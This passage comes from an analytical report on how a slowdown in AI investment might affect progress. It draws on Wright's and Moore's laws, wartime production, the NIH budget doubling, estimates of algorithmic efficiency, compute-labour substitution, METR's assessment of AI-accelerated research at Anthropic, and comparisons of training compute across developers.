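Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

cost = a × (production / b)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law, although the calculation began by assuming that cost depends only on time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) credits the argument to Sahal.

If cumulative production doubles every two years and cost halves every four, for example, both laws fit these data perfectly. Moore's law describes a halving of cost every four years, and Wright's law describes a 29 per cent fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production then begins to double only every four years, Wright's law predicts that cost will take eight years to halve, while Moore's law still predicts four years.

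Nagy and colleagues compared the laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment, with records of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each law to the data up to an earlier date and checked its forecast against what happened later. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the laws.

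The two laws nearly tied because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues calculated the exponent in Wright's law from m/g for each technology, and the results closely matched the exponents they had measured directly. Few products in their data ever had a large fall in annual output, so the two laws' predictions seldom differed.

In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found that Wright's law did only slightly better, and that the two laws usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. The advantage of Wright's law was clearest at the longest forecasting ranges, where there were few forecasts to compare.

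Nagy and colleagues tested a law, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, that combines time and production in one equation. It fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from their comparison. When two causes have always grown together, a statistical fit can split the effect between them almost arbitrarily.

AI forecasters have the same trouble separating the effects of time and compute. Extrapolating progress by date is a form of Moore's law, while models that tie progress to compute are closer to Wright's law. Because compute has grown steadily, we can learn little from either approach's past accuracy about which would remain accurate in a slump.

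### US military production in the Second World War

World War II broke the usual link between production and time, as American factories rapidly increased weapons output and later cut it to match the changing needs of the war. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used the war as a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes one cause for outside reasons.

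Studying wartime production addressed two problems. The first is that lower costs bring in more buyers in peacetime, so production may rise because costs have fallen, rather than the reverse. During the war, battlefield needs largely determined how much the factories made. The second is that production often grows exponentially, so cumulative production and time rise together and their effects on cost are hard to separate. Lafond and colleagues cite a simulation by the economist Peter Thompson in which cost depended only on time, but a standard analysis still found that experience lowered it. Wartime output rose and fell, so cumulative production and time moved together less closely.

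Production of the Ford M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 vehicles a month by September and had dropped sharply by the next spring. The labour needed per vehicle kept falling anyway. This suggests that the experience workers and managers had accumulated mattered more than the monthly rate of production.

Lafond and colleagues used three sets of data: labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles; the unit cost of more than 500 military products; and War Department contract prices. For each, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with cumulative production and how much with the passage of time.

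| Measure of cost | Average fall per month | Fall with each doubling of cumulative production | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 6.6% | about 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost | 0.8% | about 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | about 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) finds that experience and time had roughly similar effects on costs. An earlier version of the paper reached the same conclusion.

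If AI progress divided in the same way between time and cumulative effort, halving the growth of cumulative effort would halve the part of progress due to effort and leave the part due to time unchanged. Progress would eventually slow to 67 per cent of its old rate using the labour split, or 80 per cent using the unit-cost split. Most of the forecasting models discussed earlier give 50 to 75 per cent.

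The comparison is rough, partly because "time" here means everything that the growth of a product's own output doesn't explain. Military research spending also grew very fast during the war, and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for it. Some of the improvement they attribute to time may therefore have depended on money as well, and might not have continued if the government had cut all its wartime budgets together.

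The estimates also vary in quality. The labour results hold up well under different methods, but labour per unit can fall because a factory buys more machinery. When Thompson used better data on machinery for the Liberty cargo ships, he found that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning. The contract-price results are weaker, because the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues allowed each category of goods to have its own time trend, although the margin of error was wide.

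Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a few fixed designs, whereas AI researchers are trying to find new designs and would learn little from training the same model a thousand times. The wartime evidence therefore applies best to the physical side of AI, such as manufacturing chips and building data centres. For algorithms, it mainly shows that expanding an activity can speed up improvement, and that the usual correlation between the two overstates the effect. In all three sets of data, the estimated effect of experience shrank once Lafond and colleagues accounted for time.

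### The doubling of the NIH budget

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the country's main public funder of biomedical research. Congress and two presidents roughly doubled its budget, from $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, and then almost stopped increasing it. This case is closer to AI research than wartime manufacturing is, because the money paid for research. The budget also changed by political decision, although politicians may have chosen biology partly because it looked promising.

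Adjusted for general inflation, funding rose 76 per cent in five years, compared with 40 per cent in the previous decade. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found no clear evidence of a matching rise in scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine also didn't increase their share of US scientific articles between 1995 and 2005, even though they got a larger share of basic research funding.

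By 2003, real funding was about 49 per cent higher than it would have been if it had grown at the previous decade's rate. If λ is 0.5 in Jones's equation, doubling research input raises the rate of discovery by 41 per cent, so the extra funding should have raised it by about 22 per cent. An increase that large would probably be visible in a count of papers if papers tracked discoveries closely.

Paper counts may not capture the full effect of doubling the NIH's budget. Researchers may have used the money to write better papers instead of more of them, and some projects take longer than the few years covered by the data. Freeman and Van Reenen also point out that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling. They think the NIH got less from the sudden increase than it would have got from a gradual one, but they don't conclude that the money was useless.

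In a separate study that they cite, Jacob and Lefgren avoid part of this problem by comparing scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much they published. But the comparison covers only borderline proposals, and scientists who missed out could look for money elsewhere, so the study is weak evidence of what would happen if all funders cut back together.

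A surge in funding might be wasteful partly because laboratories need time to grow. Senior scientists have to hire and train staff, buy equipment and find space. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that the disruption grows faster than the expansion, so that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. Under that assumption, the same money would produce more research if it were spread over more years.

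The end of the surge was harder on researchers than the start was helpful. Biomedical research costs rose faster than general prices, and by 2007 the NIH budget bought 10.9 per cent less research than in 2004. Young scientists who had trained during the expansion were now competing for fewer grants. Between 2003 and 2006:

| | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to first-time applicants | 1,720 | 1,384 |
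| Their success rate | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Grants to experienced applicants | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Their success rate | 35.1% | 23.6% |

Applications rose over the same years because scientists who feared for their laboratories submitted more proposals. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account by Freeman and Van Reenen in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that grant holders were submitting about two proposals for every award by 2007. It suggests that this competition may also push scientists towards safer topics. So a budget cut can reduce research more than proportionally, because the remaining researchers spend more of their time seeking funding.

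Some of the damage to careers had older causes. The average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant had been rising for decades, from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005.

AI developers can adjust faster than university laboratories. They can rent more chips without waiting for a new generation of PhD students, and they find out within months whether a method works. The NIH case is therefore weak evidence about how much extra compute would speed up AI. It's better evidence that a rapid increase in funding can fail to visibly speed up output, even over five years. If AI progress didn't accelerate during the spending boom, that wouldn't prove that a cut would be harmless. The boom may have been wasteful, but a cut could still break up teams.

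### Research money that goes into higher pay

Extra research money may also raise the pay of people who would have done the research anyway. Salaries made up most US research spending at the time of Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). The number of trained scientists can't rise quickly, so when government funding increases, employers bid up the salaries of existing scientists.

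Using survey data on wages, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Civil, mining and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, didn't get the same raises, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a journalist's account of the study. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of how well government research spending works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, which would put the true effect at about 67 to 77 per cent of the estimate.

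Private companies also have to pay the higher wages, which can lead them to do less research of their own. A computer manufacturer without federal money, for example, still has to match the salaries that defence contractors offer its engineers. Total research therefore rises by less than the government's contribution.

The 18-fold figure for chips depends on an assumption about pay. Bloom and colleagues converted spending into numbers of researchers using the average income of graduates, not the pay of chip engineers. If chip engineers' pay rose faster than other graduates', research effort grew less than 18-fold. Only a very large difference in pay growth would remove the increase altogether.

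Higher costs can't explain much of the missing output at the NIH. Biomedical research prices rose only about 6 per cent more than general prices while the agency's budget doubled, so its funding still rose 66 per cent after adjusting for biomedical prices. Slow adjustment or a poor measure of output is a better explanation.

The same mechanism can reduce the effect of a spending cut on research. Suppose an AI developer raises its research payroll by 50 per cent but can find only 20 per cent more researchers, so average pay rises by 25 per cent. If the payroll and average pay later returned to their old levels, the developer would lose 17 per cent of its researchers, compared with a third if pay stayed at the higher level. Employers often find it easier to dismiss people than to cut their salaries, in which case more of the cut would fall on research.

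Compute is a large part of the cost of AI research, so the salary effect alone is probably smaller than in Goolsbee's data. But the chip shortage similarly raises the price of compute, so spending growth during the boom probably overstates the growth of both research labor and compute.

### Have AI chips improved faster since the boom?

If demand speeds up chip design, the AI boom should eventually make the price of computing power fall faster. This matters for any forecast of a slump, because when spending is flat, compute grows only through cheaper hardware.

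There is little sign so far that chip progress has accelerated much. Epoch AI puts growth in price-performance at 1.49x a year since 2023 and growth in chip speed at 1.41x a year since 2018. A doubling of transistor density every two years is also 1.41x a year. These figures measure different things, so they can't show a precise change. Taken at face value, the recent growth rate is only about 16 per cent higher on a logarithmic scale.

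Even that difference could be an accident of timing, because the doubling that came with Nvidia's Blackwell chips would account for more than half of the improvement over three years at 1.49x a year.

Prices also hide some improvements in chip design. When buyers compete for scarce chips, manufacturers can charge more for a better design, so performance per dollar improves less even if the chip is much better. Counting arithmetic operations misses some improvements too, as the faster growth in capacity to run AI agents showed. Designers may have concentrated on moving data faster because AI companies want it. Nobody can tell whether this kind of progress has sped up without the same measure for the years before the boom.

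It may also be too early to see much of the boom's effect on chip design, which could still come even if spending on AI falls. Chip companies plan their products years ahead, and Nvidia had probably begun work on Blackwell before the boom started. Bloom and colleagues also expect a sudden increase in research to suffer more from duplicated work and a shortage of talented people than a gradual one would.

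A forecaster therefore has good reason to assume that price-performance will keep growing at about 1.4x to 1.5x a year for the first few years of a slump. If chip-makers froze their research effort and price-performance behaved like transistor density, growth would take more than a decade to fall to 1.2x a year, the more pessimistic case in the theory above. It could fall that far much sooner if chip-makers' sales collapsed and they cut research sharply, because in Jones's equation with λ at 1, halving research effort immediately halves the growth rate.

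## Experiments and estimates on algorithmic progress

If developers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments on expensive chips, a slump in AI investment could stop algorithmic progress long before computing power stops getting cheaper. But algorithms might keep improving through the slump if researchers mostly need time to think, or if AI systems can do much of the research.

### How to measure better algorithms

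Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much extra training compute should have improved a model and credit the rest of the improvement to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. The estimate of algorithmic progress therefore includes everything the researchers didn't count, such as better training data.

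One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick an old model and see how much less compute or training time developers need to match it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a gain of about 1.7x a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

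These figures measure catch-up, which can be faster than progress at the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model then looks very efficient, although someone had to pay for the large one first.

Other studies compare many models at once. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that efficiency had risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly 3x a year. But the largest models also tended to use the newest methods, so the statistics can't cleanly separate the effects of size and method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could make the estimate about ten times smaller. If that reduction applies to the 22,000-fold total, the yearly gain falls to about 2.2x.

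### Why the estimates differ so much

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this problem. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, the method behind the ECI. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within a family, as Whitfill and colleagues did, using the first, second and 3.1 generations of Meta's Llama. With k fixed, any remaining improvement over time must come from b.

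The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. To match that improvement with compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). This is the central estimate, and the plausible range is 1x to 50x.

Most of that uncertainty comes from k. The two older Llama families give gains of 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x. In the Llama 3.1 family, extra compute seems to help less, so the calculation assigns more of the progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrust this result but couldn't explain it. One possible reason is the shortage of training text that Whitfill and colleagues suspected in the largest Llama 3.1 model.

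Studies also differ in what they include as algorithmic progress. The 2024 estimate covers pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Later estimates include the training that follows, which has become much more important. The change to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, may by itself have been worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models also cost more to run. In 2026, Anson Ho estimated algorithmic progress across the whole training process at 10x a year.

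| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | about 1.7x |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | about 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole process, from time horizons | 3.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Whole process, from benchmarks | 6x (1x to 50x) |
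| Ho, 2026 | Whole process | 10x |

The range of 1x to 50x narrows considerably when expressed in capability. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. With no growth in training compute, better methods would have supplied about 0.3 of those units, with a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. If training compute stood still and methods kept improving at the same pace, the trend would keep about 55 per cent of its slope, with a range of 18 to 91 per cent. The central figure supports the earlier assumption that compute and algorithms each supply about half of progress. Estimates of this kind cannot show whether methods would in fact keep improving if training compute stood still.

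### Where the gains up to 2023 came from

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and swapped or removed one part at a time. They varied the activation function (a simple calculation inside each layer), how the model represents word order, and the normalisation step that keeps its internal numbers in a workable range. They also varied how training adjusts the model and the schedule for the size of those adjustments. After each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same score.

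Most of these inventions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to Transformers, the inventions reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so some of the inventions must overlap. Even after adding published estimates for methods they hadn't tested, such as better training text, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of only about 76x, almost 300 times less than the gain they were trying to explain.

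They then trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2017 gave a ratio of about 77. By contrast, a Transformer without the later inventions improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those inventions save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

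For the compute levels of 2023, their reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352x | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7x | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | No |
| Total | about 3,360x | Mostly |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Better data, many small inventions or an error in the curves might explain the difference.

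The curves begin at about 10¹⁶ operations, and leading models in 2023 used about a million times as many, so the extrapolation is very long. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the curves by 25 per cent in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as Transformers. They calculated the 3.7x figure from published formulas, assuming that developers before 2022 followed the older advice on model size, though many may not have.

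### What happens to these gains when compute slows

If an invention saves more compute at larger scale, measured efficiency can rise without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of one unchanged design, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. Its efficiency appears to grow 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, because developers train it with 4.1 times as much compute each year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x.

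These figures imply that the advantage over the LSTM grows as training compute to the power of about 0.35 (ln 1.63 / ln 4.1). If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, from 4.1x to about 2x a year, measured efficiency would grow 28 per cent a year instead of 63. If compute stopped growing, measured efficiency would stop growing too. This slowdown would be immediate, whereas in Jones's equation discovery slows gradually as researchers use up the easier ideas.

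The 88 per cent figure overstates how much progress would have disappeared without more compute. A developer that had stayed at 2017 compute levels could still have gained about 77x by replacing its LSTM with a modern Transformer, which is slightly more than half of the 3,360x on a logarithmic scale. Once the Transformer had been invented, most of its benefit at that scale was available straight away.

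Forecasters also risk counting the same effect twice. All the leading language models are now Transformers, so the measured gain from extra compute within a family such as Llama already includes the Transformer's advantage at scale. A forecaster who uses that gain shouldn't add a further loss because Transformers beat LSTMs by less on smaller runs. The concern for the future is that newer methods might also work best at large scale. The experiments stop at inventions from 2023, before developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so they provide little evidence about the source of the faster gains estimated since then.

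A compute slowdown could also make new methods harder to find. An invention that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, and a developer short of chips may drop it. The Transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of the reconstructed gain, so missing one such invention could matter more than missing dozens of small ones. For the same reason, a year or two without a major advance wouldn't be good evidence that a budget cut had slowed research.

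Data may be another input that money can buy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers filter their training text more carefully and pay for examples and practice tasks for later training. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering was probably a one-time gain, but that developers could keep buying or generating material for later training. A chip shortage would affect this work less than a general budget cut. But there are almost no public figures on what developers spend on data, so nobody can say how large its share is.

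### What research spending buys

Economists can compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort instead of studying individual inventions. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in each input, weighted by its share of spending. They use spending shares because a sensible developer spends more on an input that contributes more. If another dollar on chips did more for research than another dollar on salaries, the developer would move money from salaries to chips until the difference disappeared.

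By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. As a rough example, suppose the other two-thirds is compute. The number of staff at leading developers has grown 2x to 3x a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3x a year. If staff and compute are weighted by these cost shares, research effort has grown about 3x a year, and compute accounts for more than 70 per cent of that growth, about the same share as in the AI Futures Project's model.

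If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halved while hiring continued as before, research effort would grow at about 64 per cent of its old rate. Algorithmic progress would eventually slow to the same fraction of its old rate. Combined with slower growth in training runs, this would mean capabilities improved at about 57 per cent of their old rate, or 50 per cent if hiring slowed as well.

This method assumes that developers know what helps their research, which outsiders can't easily check. It also describes only small changes in the mix of people and chips. In a large slowdown, researchers might find ways to manage with fewer experiments or run out of useful things to do.

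Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reviewed ways of estimating the returns to software research. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), they considered it possible that λ is larger than β, the condition for AI researchers to accelerate progress on a fixed amount of hardware. But the evidence was imperfect and varied between areas of software, and the acceleration happens only if AI labour can make up for a lack of compute.

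### Can researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily developers can replace researchers with compute, or compute with researchers. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a developer increases its compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises by one per cent relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, each input can largely replace the other, while if it is near zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

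With equal weights on research compute K and labour L, the formula for research effort is

effort = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table uses it to show what happens if research compute stays fixed while research labour grows. The equal weights are only for illustration.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5x effort | 4.6x | 35x |
| 1 | 1.4x | 3.2x | 10x |
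| 0.5 | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| Close to 0 | No change | No change | No change |

The difference between the top rows is small for a moderate slowdown with ordinary hiring, but very large if AI systems multiply research labour a hundredfold.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-year observations of pay, staff, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies increased their compute per employee by even more. Taken at face value, this puts σ at 2.58, which means compute and labour are good substitutes.

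They then tried assuming that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. The relevant input is then the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a developer can run, which equals its research compute divided by its training compute. Each of these experiments became more expensive even as the price of compute fell. The estimate of σ then drops to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is not statistically different from zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

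We can't tell from the data which version is right, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute. They assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for research as for final training runs that year. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ, but any change in the ratio over time does.

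This is an especially serious problem for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, which leaves little for wages and prices to explain. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first version is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When they used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

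*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and says it is unclear whether experiments must grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a developer randomly varies its research teams' labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

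The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is an example of research that needs little compute. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further one per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. If that rate held throughout, the whole improvement took roughly 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's full-time work. So people can find substantial speedups on small models without a large budget. But METR considers its estimate very uncertain, and methods that work on a small model may not help a large one.

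### AI systems as researchers

An AI system that does research adds labour without any hiring. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that this effect increases research effort by 9 per cent per ECI point, less than the 15 per cent needed for progress to keep speeding up by itself. The threshold is 1/(1 × 6.5), where 1 is the return to research (the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort) and 6.5 is the ECI slope.

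That comparison depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The return of 1 assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency grew 6x a year, as in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the return would be 1.6 and the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent. At 10x a year, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, and AI's contribution would already have passed it.

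Other corrections go the opposite way. The 9 per cent rests on staff's own reports, which probably exaggerate the benefit. Research effort may also have recently grown much faster than 3x. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's contributors call the calibration "very loose".

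AI systems may also make the easiest improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI system that optimises an algorithm to an apple-picking robot, which may quickly collect the fruit within its reach and leave the rest to people. A burst of progress from a new model could therefore fade, even if the model did speed up research. In the speedrun, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version that people had already optimised heavily, and the models made only small contributions.

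### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI-driven research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and spent 11 weeks examining the company's training compute, staffing, surveys and benchmark results, including results for unreleased models.

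METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

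The size of the acceleration is less certain than that interval suggests. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when it included other developers' models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI systems can check their own work, so progress on less well-defined work may have sped up less.

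Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

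Staff surveys are also inconclusive. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. Yet the company's measured progress had only about doubled. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or other limits, such as the time experiments take, may keep faster individual work from speeding up progress as much. METR (2026) judged that a similar survey, which Anthropic cited earlier in 2026, provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

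Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, gives its findings more weight. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues they show that Anthropic has already met its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic's safety policy defines this as at least twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in November that it might soon meet this definition. The study's estimate of 1.9x has a wide enough range to fit either view.

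METR's conclusion about compute applies only to the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Even if that acceleration had another cause, steady growth in training compute may still have supplied much of the underlying progress. Anthropic's total spending on compute was also growing about 4x a year, and some of that money may have paid for more experiments or for running the AI systems that assisted its researchers.

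AI assistance is already a noticeable expense. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would be $150,000 a year. In a slump, a developer would have to choose between running these agents, doing experiments and serving customers on the same chips. It could keep the agents it already had, and better algorithms would make them cheaper to run, but it couldn't expand their use as quickly.

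AI assistance could still hide the effect of a spending slump on the capability trend. Suppose Anthropic's scores are rising at 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, and AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. If a slump halved the other 1.2 but left AI's contribution unchanged, the scores would still rise at about 1.3 times the old rate. Progress would be almost a third slower than it is now, but a forecaster comparing it with the old rate would see an acceleration.

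## Comparisons between developers and between countries

Anthropic's record can't be used to separate the effect of money from that of AI assistance, because both grew at once. Comparing developers at the same date is another way to look for the effect of spending, since some spend ten times as much as others. On average, models trained with more compute are better. But several developers have matched or beaten models that used far more compute than their own, often with methods that someone else had paid to discover.

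### Training compute and test scores across 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They collected each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and calculated its training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from. They then fitted this equation:

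ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, corrected for guessing. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to it, which would raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent. The period term measures improvements in method that all developers shared. The developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" in the paper's title. The remainder is whatever else made one model better than another.

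Across the whole sample, compute accounts for 32 per cent of the differences in performance, the developer for 14 per cent and the remainder for 47 per cent. Among ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45 per cent. The sample probably makes the remainder look large, because about 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data trace back to only 211 base models. Many entries are adapted versions of the same model, with nearly the same compute but different scores.

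Compute matters much more at the frontier. It accounts for 77 per cent of the fitted performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first year of the data, and 88 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best at the end. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. In the regression, extra compute contributes 2.9, which is more than the entire gain. Shared methods add 0.7 and the developer adds 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute predicted, which subtracts 1.3.

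That result depends on some doubtful compute figures. Mertens and colleagues had to use a website's estimates for closed models, including about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁶, about a tenth as much. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.1. The slope is also uncertain. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, tenfold more compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. With the lower figure and this slope, compute would explain about half of the gain. A new regression on corrected figures might give a steeper slope and restore some of compute's lost contribution.

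Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model at the end. Compute then contributes 1.5 of a gain of about 1.8. But their figure for V3's training compute is 19 times Epoch AI's, probably because their formula counts the whole network, while V3 uses only a small part of it for each word. With Epoch AI's figure, compute's contribution would shrink to about 0.5. The finding that compute drives most frontier progress therefore seems less secure than the 80 to 90 per cent in the paper's summary suggests. The sample also excludes ten reasoning models, and adding them made frontier progress depend less on scale.

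Methods matter more below the frontier, however the results are interpreted. The compute that major developers needed to reach a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period, with shared methods and company advantages contributing about equally. The most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers did for the same score. But a company's measured advantage can come partly from distilling a larger model, whose compute this comparison leaves out.

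### Developers that break the pattern

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for models from several developers. The scores have margins of error of several points, and Epoch AI marks the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | December 2024 (updated version) | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 131 |
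| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 138 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

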